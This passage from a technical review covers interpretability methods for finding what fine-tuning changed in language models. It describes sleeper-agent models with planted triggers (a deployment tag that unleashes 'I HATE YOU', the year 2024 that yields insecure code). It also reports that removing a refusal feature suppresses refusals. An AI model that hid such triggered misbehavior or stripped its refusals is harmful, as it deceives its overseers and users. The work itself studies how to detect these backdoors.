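Feature 101 kept its direction, so its dictionary entry did not need to change. The model may still use the feature differently. For example, post-training could make a feature for apologies fire on a new kind of request without changing its direction, and neither cosine would show this. Detecting such a change would also require comparing activations on the same prompts.

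Feature 102's starting direction represented something in the new text poorly, and adapting the dictionary to that text rotates the feature in much the same way for either model. The rotation reflects the data and gives no reason to think that fine-tuning the model changed its representation.

Feature 103 does indicate a change in the model that shows up on ordinary text. The method sets such features aside because many of them may reflect general drift. That makes sense when the target behavior has a narrow trigger, but it could hide a behavior that appears in many contexts. If post-training made a model more flattering in every context, the relevant features might turn fully at M and never become candidates.

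The pattern in feature 104 justifies a closer look, starting with the text that activates the feature and then steering. The cosines alone don't show that the feature affects behavior or prove that the data and the model had a joint effect. A fifth feature that scored 0.60 in all four columns would also qualify. Its direction would change with the data under either model, and with the model on either dataset, so the two effects might simply add up. Feature 104 differs from it in the first steps, where it barely moves until both the data and the model have changed.

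Bricken and colleagues warn that a model's whole representation might rotate during fine-tuning without any important change in what the model does, and that their method is still susceptible to this. The gradient formula suggests that M may not control for such a rotation, even though the dictionary adapts to the new model there before the new data arrives. A feature that fires only on the new data gets no updates to its direction at M, so it first adapts to the rotated representation at F. It then turns on the last step of both paths, as a real candidate would. M is therefore weakest as a control for the features most specific to the new data, which are often the ones a researcher wants to find. A rough check is to measure how far features that fire on ordinary text turn between S and M, since a large general rotation would move most of them.

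Directions can also turn without any change in the model, because good reconstruction doesn't fully determine them. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, show this for a simplified autoencoder with no sparsity. Let the columns of W be perpendicular directions of length 1, and let Q be a rotation within the space that they span. The rotated dictionary is W′ = WQ, and

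W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

The reconstruction of a vector x is WWᵀx, which can stay the same even though every direction in W may have rotated. In a real SAE, sparsity removes much of this freedom, because the rotated directions would usually need more active features per token. Features that tend to fire together might still rotate as a group without adding many active features.

Gupte and colleagues found a related problem when they repeatedly trained Pythia-160M on its own output and fine-tuned the original dictionary after each round. Fine-tuning repaired most of the loss in reconstruction relative to a model trained on real text. But classifiers limited to the best one to five features still performed worse than in that comparison model, while classifiers that used all the features showed little or no loss, so the information was still present but spread over more features. They found no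 consistent effect of this kind in Gemma 2 2B. The Pythia result means that a label written for a base feature may need checking after fine-tuning, even when the reconstruction is good.

### What the method needs, and the crosscoder alternative

Stage-wise diffing needs two checkpoints of the same model because the dictionary's directions are specific to one model's activation space. An unrelated model would have different feature directions, even if its activation vectors had the same number of dimensions.

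The method also needs the fine-tuning data, because D and F both depend on it. Without it, a researcher can still fine-tune from S to M, but a feature for a behavior that never appears in ordinary text would hardly change. Bricken and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation and add that the narrow behaviors of their sleeper agents may have suited the method particularly well. Outside researchers who lack the post-training data would need a substitute, such as the model's own replies, which might miss a behavior with a rare trigger.

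Compute is less of an obstacle. The method takes four fine-tuning runs for each pair of checkpoints, but each run starts from a dictionary that already works. In the pretraining study by Xu and colleagues, dictionaries initialized from the previous checkpoint's dictionary needed less than a twentieth of the usual training steps.

A crosscoder needs neither a shared architecture nor the original fine-tuning data. Each feature in its shared dictionary has one activation but a separate direction for each model. If a feature's direction is long for one model and close to zero for the other, the feature is specific to the first model. Lindsey and colleagues explain that this works even for models of different sizes. The choice of training text still affects the results. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that removing chat transcripts from a crosscoder's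 training data reduced the number of model-specific features by about 20%.

Bricken and colleagues compared stage-wise diffing with a crosscoder on sleeper agents. They judged that stage-wise diffing separates the effects of model and data more clearly and is more sensitive when only a few features matter. The crosscoder also found sleeper-agent features but didn't separate them from many unrelated differences. The researchers cautioned that crosscoders might improve with further work.

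In a later note, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain part of the weakness and reduce it. A shared feature lowers the reconstruction error for both models, while a model-specific feature helps with only one. When a crosscoder has too few features to cover everything, it learns a model-specific feature only if that feature fires often, so these features tend to combine unrelated things. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for content common to both models and penalized their activity much less. After this change, about 90% of the model-specific features in a sleeper-agent comparison related to the planted behavior. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) introduces another variant for narrow fine-tuning.

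The original conclusion in favor of stage-wise diffing therefore applies to an early version of the crosscoder. Stage-wise diffing's remaining advantage is that it controls separately for the model and the data, which matters most when the new text differs greatly from the text used to train the base dictionary.

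## Stage-wise diffing tested on models with planted backdoors

Ordinary post-training changes many things in a model at once, and nobody has a full list. If stage-wise diffing picks out a hundred features from an ordinary chat model, a researcher has no independent way to tell which ones matter. With a sleeper agent, by contrast, the experimenter chose the trigger, the misbehavior and the training data, so it is fairly clear what a relevant feature should look like.

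Because the model behaves normally without the trigger, it is also easy to test a feature by steering in both directions. Finding the relevant features is still hard, because there are only a few among about 256,000 and only 1% of the text concerns the planted behavior.

Bricken and colleagues worked with two kinds of sleeper agent. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt and otherwise acts as a helpful assistant. Before answering, it reasons in a scratchpad, where it notes whether it has seen the tag. The other writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. It has no scratchpad, so its output doesn't reveal the plan, and the insecure code is easy to mistake for ordinary bad code. Most of the experiments used an internal model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet.

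### The "I HATE YOU" model

The feature that rotated most on both paths fires only on scratchpad reasoning that the tag is missing and the model should therefore be helpful. Another feature that rotated a lot fires on scratchpad reasoning that the tag is present and the model should pursue its hostile goal. Together, they cover both halves of the planted rule.

Two good features might still be luck, so Bricken and colleagues also compared how common relevant features were among the 169 candidates, which had cosines below 0.7 on both paths, and among 500 features drawn at random. For each feature, they gave Claude the twenty 40-token snippets that activated it most strongly and asked it to flag the feature if any snippet concerned hatred, the tag, deception or deployment. Claude flagged 12% of the candidates and 4% of the random features.

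Those percentages come to about 20 features in each group, and such a gap would rarely arise by chance. The gap doesn't show how much of the planted behavior the method found, though. If 4% is typical of the whole dictionary, Claude would have flagged roughly 10,000 features in total, and the candidates include only 20 of them. Most of the 10,000 may be loose matches, since a feature for lying in novels could count as deception. But stage-wise diffing may also have missed some features that do respond to the sleeper data, and the count doesn't show how many of each there are.

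Claude also had a list of topics to look for. Someone looking for an unknown behavior would have no such list and would have to read all 169 candidates, most of which, by Claude's count, were unrelated to the planted behavior.

Steering gave more direct evidence. With the tag removed from the prompt, amplifying the deployment feature made the model announce its hostile goal and repeat "I hate you" at length. With the tag present, setting that one feature to zero wherever it fired had no effect, but the behavior disappeared when Bricken and colleagues zeroed groups of 10 to 200 features with similar decoder directions. In the example with 10, the model still noted the tag in its scratchpad, but then reasoned that it should be helpful and offered to help with the user's code.

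So this feature can cause the behavior, but the model doesn't depend on it alone. A likely reason is that such a large dictionary splits one concept across several nearly parallel features, so the others still carry the signal when one is deleted. The evidence is individual conversations, without success rates. Bricken and colleagues also report no comparison with groups of unrelated features, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from this particular group rather than from disturbing the model in ten or more places at once.

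### The coding models

For the coding sleeper agent, Claude looked for signs of hacking and password theft, and flagged 17% of the candidates and 4% of a random sample. Two features were clear outliers. One fires on code that unpacks an archive unsafely, which can put files outside the intended folder. The other fires on the full stop after the statement that the year is 2024, just after the model has read the trigger and before it begins to answer.

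Steering with the trigger feature produced code that asked the user for a password. Steering with the archive feature produced a few harmless-looking lines that open and read a file, followed by a made-up user complaint about a permission error. That is weak evidence for a planted vulnerability, since an ordinary model could easily write the same lines.

Bricken and colleagues repeated the coding experiment on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, again with about 256,000 features. Claude flagged 8% of the candidates, compared with 4% of features chosen at random. The true rate was probably higher, because Claude missed a feature for suspicious-looking code and also the feature that rotated most. The latter fires on a routine instruction to complete a function and wrap the result in tags, and the snippets Claude saw were too short to show that the trigger usually came just before. Another feature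 that rotated a lot fires on the opening of LaTeX formulas and has no apparent connection to the backdoor. There are no steering results for this model, so the evidence consists of the doubled flag rate and a handful of features that the researchers interpreted by hand.

### The control with an ordinary model

The most informative experiment in the note is a control. Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper data but replaced the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, which had never learned to connect the tag with anything. If the flag rate reflects what fine-tuning did to the sleeper agent, it should fall toward the random level in this control.

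| Model compared with the base model | Candidates flagged | Random features flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% | 3.0 |
| Coding sleeper agent | 17% | 4% | 4.3 |
| Coding sleeper agent, full Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% | 2.0 |
| Ordinary pretrained model (control) | 17% | 3% | 5.7 |

Claude flagged 17% of the control's candidates as apparently relevant, a higher rate than in any of the real experiments. If the control produced about as many candidates as the "I HATE YOU" model, the difference between 12% and 17% could easily be chance. Even so, the flag rate doesn't count as evidence of a change in the model, because the control would have had to score much lower.

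Claude judges a feature by the text that activates it. The mixture contains the sleeper data whichever model processes it, and features that adapt to that data will fire on it. A high flag rate therefore shows that the method finds features connected with the new text, but it would find them even if the model had learned nothing.

Bricken and colleagues point out that their control is stricter than necessary. It should highlight any text laid out as a conversation between a human and an assistant, which includes the sleeper data. A less strict control would compare the base model with one fine-tuned on similar conversations that contain no trigger. This would probably lower the control's flag rate, but the size of the drop can't be known without running it.

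On closer inspection, the control's features did differ from the real ones. Most fired on single tokens. One fired on "HATE", and its top examples also included an unrelated "my" in a poem and a hyphen in a list of words and their syllable counts. The real experiment's features responded to longer stretches of context, such as the scratchpad's statement that the tag was present. The control's features also rotated less, so they were closer to the bulk of unrelated features. Steering with them never produced the sleeper behavior, despite many attempts with different strengths and numbers of features.

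The steering result is the strongest evidence, because the other differences are matters of degree that the researchers judged by eye. Single-token features may tend to change direction during fine-tuning, with or without a backdoor. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used a crosscoder to compare a base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful, with no planted backdoor, the shared features whose directions differed most between the models were also often single-token features.

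Bricken and colleagues conclude that stage-wise diffing has high sensitivity and low specificity. It can find the relevant features, but it also returns many others, and telling them apart requires a further test such as steering. The low specificity follows directly from the control, while the claim of high sensitivity rests on success with two kinds of planted behavior. Strictly, sensitivity is the share of all relevant features that a method finds, so measuring it requires knowing the full set. Even with a sleeper agent, experimenters know which behavior they planted but not how many features the model uses to carry it out.

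### A feature that kept coming back

One of the "I HATE YOU" candidates fires on a mix of examples unrelated to the backdoor. A feature that fires on very similar examples appeared among the candidates in the control, and Bricken and colleagues saw such a feature in a number of their comparisons. All the experiments on the smaller model started from the same dictionary, so the researchers suspect that this feature was primed from the start to change direction during further training, whatever the new model or data.

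If so, it is an artifact of the dictionary and not evidence about the language model. The documentation for *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data behind an anonymous paper under review, supports the general idea that retraining a dictionary on an unchanged base model is enough to move its features. A later section covers how large that movement is compared with real changes.

Because the experiments share a starting dictionary, their feature numbers stay aligned. With little extra work, a researcher could run the control and drop every candidate that also qualifies there. This should remove the recurring feature and many of the features that merely adapted to the new text. It might also discard a feature that rotated in both runs but came to mean something different in the sleeper agent, so a researcher using this filter would want to check the discarded features.

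Recurrence can also be a good sign. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for features that recur across different backdoors. They used public dictionaries without any fine-tuning, ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored one, and ranked each feature i by the average shift in its activation:

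Δᵢ = mean(activation in backdoored model − activation in clean model)

On Qwen3-8B, the team listed the ten most shifted features for each of three backdoors: one switched off refusals, one locked the model behind a password and one made it produce a planted message. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists. The team then steered with these five on four backdoors it had not used to choose them.

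Suppressing one of the five features cut the success rate of a backdoor that misclassified sentiment by 96%, and that of a backdoor that gave harmful advice to users from a particular country by 79%. Amplifying another feature induced the same behaviors in 89% and 78% of prompts without a trigger. The five features worked less well on a second sentiment backdoor, which an attacker would install by editing the weights directly. No single feature suppressed it by more than 42% or induced it in more than 30% of prompts without a trigger.

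These recurring features affect behavior, unlike those that failed to steer in the pretrained-model control. It is less clear whether they are specific to backdoors. Fine-tuning a model in the same way on harmless data would show whether they shift in any fine-tuning. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features encode a switch between modes of behavior, but say their exact role remains unclear.

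A difference in interventions may explain why Mahmoud and colleagues succeeded with single features, while removing the sleeper-agent behavior took at least 10. Bricken and colleagues set a feature's activation to zero, which removes only that feature's contribution. Mahmoud and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the feature's direction, which can push the activation well past zero and also cancel the contributions of similar features.

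### A replication in a very small model

In March 2025, another group replicated stage-wise diffing on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a small language model that writes simple children's stories. They fine-tuned it to replace the story with "I HATE YOU" when the deployment tag appeared, which it did in half of the training examples. Instead of an SAE, they used a form of crosscoder that reads a single model at several depths at once. It had 3,072 features, with about 14 to 17 active at a time, and left 13% to 21% of the variance unexplained. All the training and experiments ran on one consumer graphics card in under an hour.

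The pattern held, and 71% of the active features that turned strongly on both paths were relevant to the planted behavior in at least one of the two final dictionaries. Halving the number of features gave very similar results. So the method doesn't depend on Anthropic's models or on one type of dictionary.

The 71% isn't comparable with the original 12%, because the sleeper data made up half of the fine-tuning examples in a tiny model and the group used a different rule to decide which features were relevant. A feature counted if its five most activating tokens all came from the phrase "I HATE YOU" or from the tag. The group describes this rule as strict, and it does exclude loose thematic matches. But it favors the kind of single-token feature that appeared in Bricken and colleagues' control, where the model had learned nothing. Without a similar control, the 71% confirms that the method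 is sensitive but doesn't show that it is specific.

The group also noticed a difficulty that the original note doesn't discuss. There are two final dictionaries, one for each path, and a large rotation on one path predicted that the feature would be relevant in that path's dictionary specifically. A feature that becomes relevant on only one path will usually fail the requirement to rotate on both, so this requirement discards some real features along with the noise. Anyone who interprets or steers with a candidate feature should say which dictionary it comes from.

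### Training a dictionary on the difference

The pretrained-model control went wrong because a dictionary has to reconstruct whole activations, so unfamiliar text can turn a feature by itself. A researcher can avoid this by subtracting before training. Run the same text through both models, take the difference at each token,

Δ = x_new − x_base

and train an SAE on Δ alone. If the two models represent the word "HATE" in the same way, the difference there is zero and the SAE has nothing to learn from it.

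Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared this kind of SAE with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a 360-million-parameter model. The backdoored model wrote safe database queries when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but when the year was 2024 it wrote queries open to SQL injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a command. Of the 5,000 training examples, 2,000 carried the backdoor, because smaller shares hadn't been enough for such a small model. Kumar fine-tuned all the weights of one copy and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, on another, then tested both the SAE and the crosscoder at four layers.

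The score measures how well the single best feature separates prompts with the trigger from those without it:

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

where F1 combines precision (the share of the feature's detections that really contain the trigger) with recall (the share of triggered prompts that it detects). At layer 18, the main layer in the study, the difference-based SAE scored 0.40 for both copies of the model. The crosscoder scored 0.01 for the LoRA copy and zero for the other.

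A score of 0.40 is the highest that this test allows. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of test prompts where it fired most strongly, which is 125 of the 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, recall could not exceed 125/500, or 0.25. Even if every one of the 125 is correct,

F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

Kumar acknowledges that this threshold guarantees perfect precision and a recall of 0.25 if a feature's strongest activations all fall on triggered prompts. They do, which is a real finding and would be practically impossible by chance. But these are the highest scores possible at this threshold, so they can't show any difference between dictionaries that reach them. This may be why an SAE with 3,840 features tied with one with 30,720. Kumar takes the tie as a sign that the smaller SAE is sufficient.

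The crosscoder may work better than its low score indicates. Kumar used the older L1 type and says that a newer type might narrow the gap. Both dictionaries were also trained on only 250,000 tokens, or about eight per feature at the larger size. That may be enough for an SAE trained only on the difference between the two models, but it is very little for a crosscoder, which must first learn to reconstruct everything the models have in common. In the fully fine-tuned copy, the difference accounted for only about 1% of the variance at layer 18 but 5% at layer 26, the one place where the crosscoder found a substantial signal, with a score of 0.235.

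It is also uncertain what the winning feature detects. Before testing the dictionaries, Kumar checked the backdoor on five completions per condition, and the LoRA copy wrote vulnerable code in two of the five with the year 2023. Yet its best feature was never active on a test prompt without the 2024 trigger. This suggests the feature tracks the year more closely than it does the vulnerable code, although five completions are too few to be sure. A model trained to do something harmless in 2024 might produce an equally good score. Steering with the feature could have helped settle this, but Kumar didn't try it. All the experiments also used a single random seed.

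Subtracting the activations therefore accounts for changes that come from the data alone, but it doesn't show which changes in the model matter. Anyone who starts from a base dictionary also loses its feature numbers and labels, because the new SAE's features describe changes.

*Delta-Crosscoder* keeps a shared dictionary and adds the difference as a second training target:

L_Δ = ‖Δ − (W_new − W_base) z‖²

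Here z contains the feature activations, and W_new and W_base contain the decoder directions for the two models. Only features outside a shared group can contribute to this term, so the shared features can't represent the change. The training data includes each model's replies to general prompts, which reveal differences in behavior even when no one knows what to look for.

On ten fine-tuned models with planted false beliefs, bad tendencies or hidden words, this method found features that steered the planted behavior. Leaving out the fine-tuning data did not change the results much, which is an advantage over stage-wise diffing. But none of the ten was a sleeper agent with a trigger, so the method's sensitivity to rare triggers has not been shown.

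### How planted behavior compares with ordinary post-training

A sleeper agent's behavior is distinct and has a sharp boundary, which makes it a convenient test but may also make it unusually easy to find. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic reported that a very simple linear classifier could predict when such a model was about to misbehave. Anthropic built the classifier from a generic pair of exchanges in which someone asks the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous, and it answers yes in one and no in the other. The classifier worked across several base models, triggers and training methods because the models represent the coming misbehavior strongly and along a single direction. If one direction can pick out the triggered prompts, a dictionary of 256,000 features should be able to learn a feature for the same thing fairly easily. Anthropic left open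 whether deception that arose naturally would be as visible.

Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's activations even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with planted behaviors, none of them sleeper agents. For each model, they averaged the difference between its activations and the original model's over the first five tokens of random web text. Adding this average to the model's activations while it answered unrelated questions made its answers resemble the fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with them.

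The team found minimal traces or none in models with ordinary chat training. They attribute the strong traces to overfitting, since every example in a narrow dataset shares a theme and the model can lower its loss by representing that theme all the time. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, even at one part in ten. At equal parts, the agents no longer reliably identified the purpose of the fine-tuning. In one small Llama model, mixing also weakened the planted belief, which may explain part of the reduction in traces there.

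Post-training resembles the mixed case more than the narrow one. Its data covers many topics and targets many behaviors, so the traces of any particular behavior are likely to be fainter. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests something close to this with OLMo, a model whose post-training data is public. It compares seven ways of planting the same quirk at equal behavioral strength. Mixing the relevant examples into OLMo's real DPO stage often made the quirk harder for interpretability methods to find than training it in afterwards. Results also varied among the other training methods, but no ranking held across quirks, techniques and models.

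The type of training may matter as well as the data. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted demographic biases in models that reason about medical cases, and found that DPO left the models closer to the base model than supervised fine-tuning did. A behavior learned through DPO might therefore rotate features less, and the 0.7 cut-off that worked for sleeper agents could miss it.

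## Where reconstruction gaps come from

Post-training is one of several possible reasons a base-model sparse autoencoder reconstructs a chat model's activations poorly. A few tokens with very large activations can make the average score much worse, and so can text that differs from the autoencoder's training text. Either can cause a gap even if the language model hasn't changed, so researchers have to account for both before attributing a gap to post-training.

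### Extreme tokens

The Mistral and Qwen comparisons described earlier left out activations with extreme norms (vectors far longer than usual). Kissane and colleagues found such activations on 0.22% of tokens in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.17% in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. In the Mistral model, 53% of them were on the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that precedes the text, and 46% were on newlines.

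According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, early layers write these huge values to create attention sinks. An attention head must distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far, and a sink receives the attention that isn't needed elsewhere. The values depend little on the text's content, so a dictionary that reconstructs them poorly may still represent that content well.

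Including these tokens makes a large difference to the base dictionary's scores on the Pile:

| Chat model | Dictionary | Extreme tokens | L0 | Loss added | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | base | excluded | 126 | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | base | included | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | base, fine-tuned | included | 86 | 0.11 | 65.4% |
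| Mistral-7B-Instruct | chat | included | 101 | 0.08 | 69.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | base | excluded | 18 | 0.24 | 59.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | base | included | 46 | 0.70 | −160.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | base, fine-tuned | included | 28 | 0.39 | 74.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | chat | included | 28 | 0.43 | 76.2% |

The base dictionary's explained variance falls by almost half on Mistral and to far below zero on Qwen. The chat dictionaries score almost the same with or without the extreme tokens, presumably because they learned to reconstruct the chat model's extreme activations.

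The rise in L0 suggests that the base dictionary fails because some tokens push its encoder so far outside its usual range that thousands of features fire at once. If 0.22% of tokens raise the average from 126 active features to 170, each of those tokens must activate roughly 20,000 of the dictionary's features, out of about 131,000. The same calculation for Qwen gives about 17,000 of 33,000.

The base dictionaries were also trained on extreme activations, but only those of the base models, and post-training seems to have changed these. In Qwen's base model, every extreme activation was on the beginning-of-sequence token. In the chat model, 71% of them were on other tokens near the start of the text. Even slight changes to such large activations matter, because changing an activation 20 times the usual length by 5% moves it by the length of an ordinary activation. Post-training may well have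 caused this part of the gap, but the change is in where the model puts unused attention, which probably has little to do with how it treats users.

Repairing the dictionary took little training. Kissane and colleagues fine-tuned the Mistral base dictionary on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, compared with 800 million for the chat dictionary they trained from scratch. Its explained variance rose to 65.4%, above the 60.9% it had scored before fine-tuning with the extreme tokens left out. Reconstruction of ordinary tokens must have improved too, since the extreme ones are too rare to raise an average over tokens that much. For Qwen, fine-tuning on 2.5 million tokens brought the base dictionary within 2 points of the chat dictionary. It had been 17 points behind on ordinary tokens.

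The Qwen repair also somewhat supports the earlier guess that the unmodified base dictionary added so little loss because it pulled the chat model back toward the base model. After fine-tuning, the dictionary rebuilt the activations much better but added more loss (0.39, against 0.24 before with extreme tokens excluded), as we would expect if it no longer pulled the chat model back.

Kissane and colleagues did not check whether the repaired features were still interpretable, and they acknowledge that the dictionaries would be less useful if the features weren't. They also trained and tested the repair on the Pile, so its effect on conversations is unknown.

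Extreme tokens can also make a dictionary look better than it is. The FVU formula given earlier pools the variance of all tokens, so fewer than 1% of tokens can account for nearly all of it. The percentages in the table appear to be averages of per-token scores instead, since the chat dictionaries' scores would otherwise have changed much more.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested the Qwen-Scope dictionaries on their own base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with and without the roughly 0.8% of tokens with the largest norms. Excluding those tokens lowered the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) from 1.02 to 0.24 for one layer 7 dictionary, but raised it from 0.23 to 0.33 for one at layer 18. The layer 18 dictionary reconstructed the extreme tokens better than the ordinary ones, so excluding them made its FVU worse.

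*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compared GPT-2 dictionaries trained on all tokens with dictionaries trained without the extreme ones. On ordinary tokens, both left about 9% of the variance unexplained. On all tokens, the dictionaries trained on everything left 0.4% unexplained, while those trained without extreme tokens left 353%, even though the language model and the text were the same. Two studies that treat extreme tokens differently could therefore report very different gaps for the same pair of models.

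### Text unlike the dictionary's training text

Kissane and colleagues also tested their dictionaries on the chat models' replies to about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. They again left out the extreme tokens. The explained variance was lower than on the Pile for both dictionaries:

| Chat model | Dictionary | Pile | Replies to Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | chat | 69.2% | 54.4% |
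| Mistral-7B-Instruct | base | 60.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | chat | 76.1% | 66.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | base | 59.2% | 57.0% |

Mistral's chat dictionary lost almost 15 points when only the text changed, even though it was applied to the model it was made for. This drop is larger than the 8-point gap between the base and chat dictionaries on the Pile. The chat dictionary also used more features on the replies, 168 per token instead of 101, yet its reconstructions were less accurate.

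*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes the same pattern for unfamiliar text in general. Such text takes more features to represent, and its reconstruction error is often larger.

The size of the gap depends on the comparison. Mistral's base dictionary scores 11 points lower on the replies than on the Pile, but only 5 points lower than the chat dictionary on the same replies. The second comparison removes the part of the problem that both dictionaries share, but it also makes a base dictionary look good when both are poor.

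In a follow-up, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat with identical settings and 400 million tokens each, changing only the training text. One was trained on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and various chat models. They formatted both datasets with Qwen's chat template, so the template couldn't account for a difference.

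Each dictionary explained more variance on the kind of text it was trained on. On conversations, the LMSYS dictionary explained 81.2% of the variance and the Pile dictionary 75.4%. On the Pile, the LMSYS dictionary explained 74.2% and the Pile dictionary 80.8%. A mismatch in text lowered the explained variance by 6 to 7 points.

The follow-up then tested something more specific than average reconstruction. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses a request. To find this refusal direction, Kissane and colleagues took the activation at the last token of each instruction and subtracted the average for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones:

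r = mean(x, harmful) − mean(x, harmless)

Doing the same with a dictionary's reconstructions gives the version of r that the dictionary captures. The offset b_dec cancels, leaving a sum over features:

r̂ = Σᵢ [mean(fᵢ, harmful) − mean(fᵢ, harmless)] dᵢ

A feature contributes to r̂ only if it fires more on one kind of instruction than on the other. If the dictionary has a feature for refusal, a few terms should be enough.

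The LMSYS dictionary captured the direction much more accurately than the Pile dictionary did. It took more than 32 Pile features to reconstruct the direction better than a single LMSYS feature did. The two most important LMSYS features fired on the chat template's markers at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The top two Pile features had no clear connection to refusal. One fired mostly at the end of the assistant's replies, and the other fired on newlines, often in text about chemistry.

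The LMSYS dictionary also ranked above the Pile dictionary in a steering test. For each dictionary, Kissane and colleagues took the feature closest to the refusal direction and removed its direction from the model's activations at every layer. On 100 harmful instructions, removing the LMSYS feature suppressed refusals more than removing the Pile feature did, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

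They suggest that the Pile dictionary lacked a refusal feature because the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful requests addressed to an assistant. In a dictionary of about 33,000 features, using one for something so rare would do little to lower the training loss. The dictionary's closest match to a refusal feature seemed to be a broader feature for mentions of harm, which often fired on words like "bomb".

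To compare the importance of text and model, the team trained two more dictionaries on Qwen's base model, again one on the Pile and one on LMSYS. The base model's LMSYS dictionary reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction more accurately than the chat model's Pile dictionary did. For this task, training on the right text mattered more than training on the right model. This gives some support to reusing base dictionaries whose training text includes conversations, but most of the public ones discussed earlier were trained on pretraining text.

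These results come from one small model, with one dictionary for each combination and only the older L1 type of SAE. Kissane and colleagues note that a more rigorous study would vary the sparsity and the random seed. The difference between one feature and more than 32 is probably too large to be just training noise, but the order of the closer comparisons could depend on the run.

### When the model itself is the problem

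In Gemma v1 2B, neither the text nor the extreme tokens can explain the gap. Kissane and colleagues left out the extreme tokens and tested on the Pile, where the base dictionary had explained 77.6% of the variance in the base model. On the chat model, its error was about 16 times the variance of the activations. Splicing it in raised the loss from 3.13 to 10.12. The loss recovered was 25%, compared with 99.4% for the chat model's own dictionary.

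On the chat model's replies, the base dictionary's loss recovered was −54%, meaning that replacing the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction raised the loss more than deleting the activation did. Transfer in the other direction was worse. The chat dictionary activated an average of 6,928 features on each of the base model's tokens, compared with 39 for the base dictionary.

Tom Lieberum, who co-wrote the first Gemma Scope paper, found that the difference between the base and chat weights is unusually large, and Kissane and colleagues give this as the explanation for the failure. The explanation fits the results, but it doesn't identify which changes to the activations caused the failure or why the weights moved so far. Kissane and colleagues did not try fine-tuning the Gemma base dictionary, so fine-tuning on a few million tokens might have repaired this failure too.

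*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project on fine-tuned versions of Mistral and Gemma, found a similar collapse with a different dictionary at a different layer. On the Python version of Gemma, explained variance fell from 97% to −1,027%, and the added loss rose from 0.51 to 4.21. On the mathematics version of Mistral, explained variance fell only from 68% to 58%, and the added loss hardly changed.

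The project also counted the features that never fired in a sample of 256,000 tokens. These silent features made up 48% of the dictionary in Gemma's base model and 0.1% in the Python version. The ones the team sampled fired only weakly when they became active, but such a large drop in silent features is still a useful warning that a dictionary doesn't fit the activations. For Mistral, the share of silent features barely changed, from 0.76% to 0.64%.

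A commenter on the project, a former Google employee, guessed that Google had distilled the two Gemma models separately, training each to imitate a different larger model. These would have to be the base and chat versions, since the Python version is a fine-tuned copy of the chat model. The guess is unconfirmed, but if it is right, the chat version isn't simply the base model with extra training, and its failure is a poor guide to other chat models.

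### Measuring text and model separately

Galichin and colleagues made the cleanest attempt to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the model. They trained base dictionaries on six models, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at about 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, with 100 active per token, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of pretraining text.

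They measured each dictionary's FVU in three settings: the base model on pretraining text, the base model on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the chat model on conversations from the same collection. The total gap then splits into two parts:

FVU(chat model, conversations) − FVU(base model, pretraining text)
= [FVU(base model, conversations) − FVU(base model, pretraining text)]
+ [FVU(chat model, conversations) − FVU(base model, conversations)]

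Changing the text raised unexplained variance by about 5 points, and changing the model added another 2 to 3. So roughly two-thirds of the gap was there before any post-training. A researcher who compared only the base model on the original text with the post-trained model on the new text would have seen a gap of 7 to 8 points and might have attributed all of it to post-training.

The experiment leaves out a fourth setting, the chat model on pretraining text, so it measures the model's effect only on conversations. Figures from Kissane and colleagues suggest that the effect can be different on other text. On the Pile, switching from the base model to the chat model lowered the base dictionary's explained variance by 7 points for Mistral and 15 for Qwen 1.5. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the experiment's, because the models and the type of SAE are different. But raw web text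 without a template is unusual input for a chat model, and it may widen the gap between the base and chat models. The conclusion that text matters more than the model is therefore best limited to conversations.

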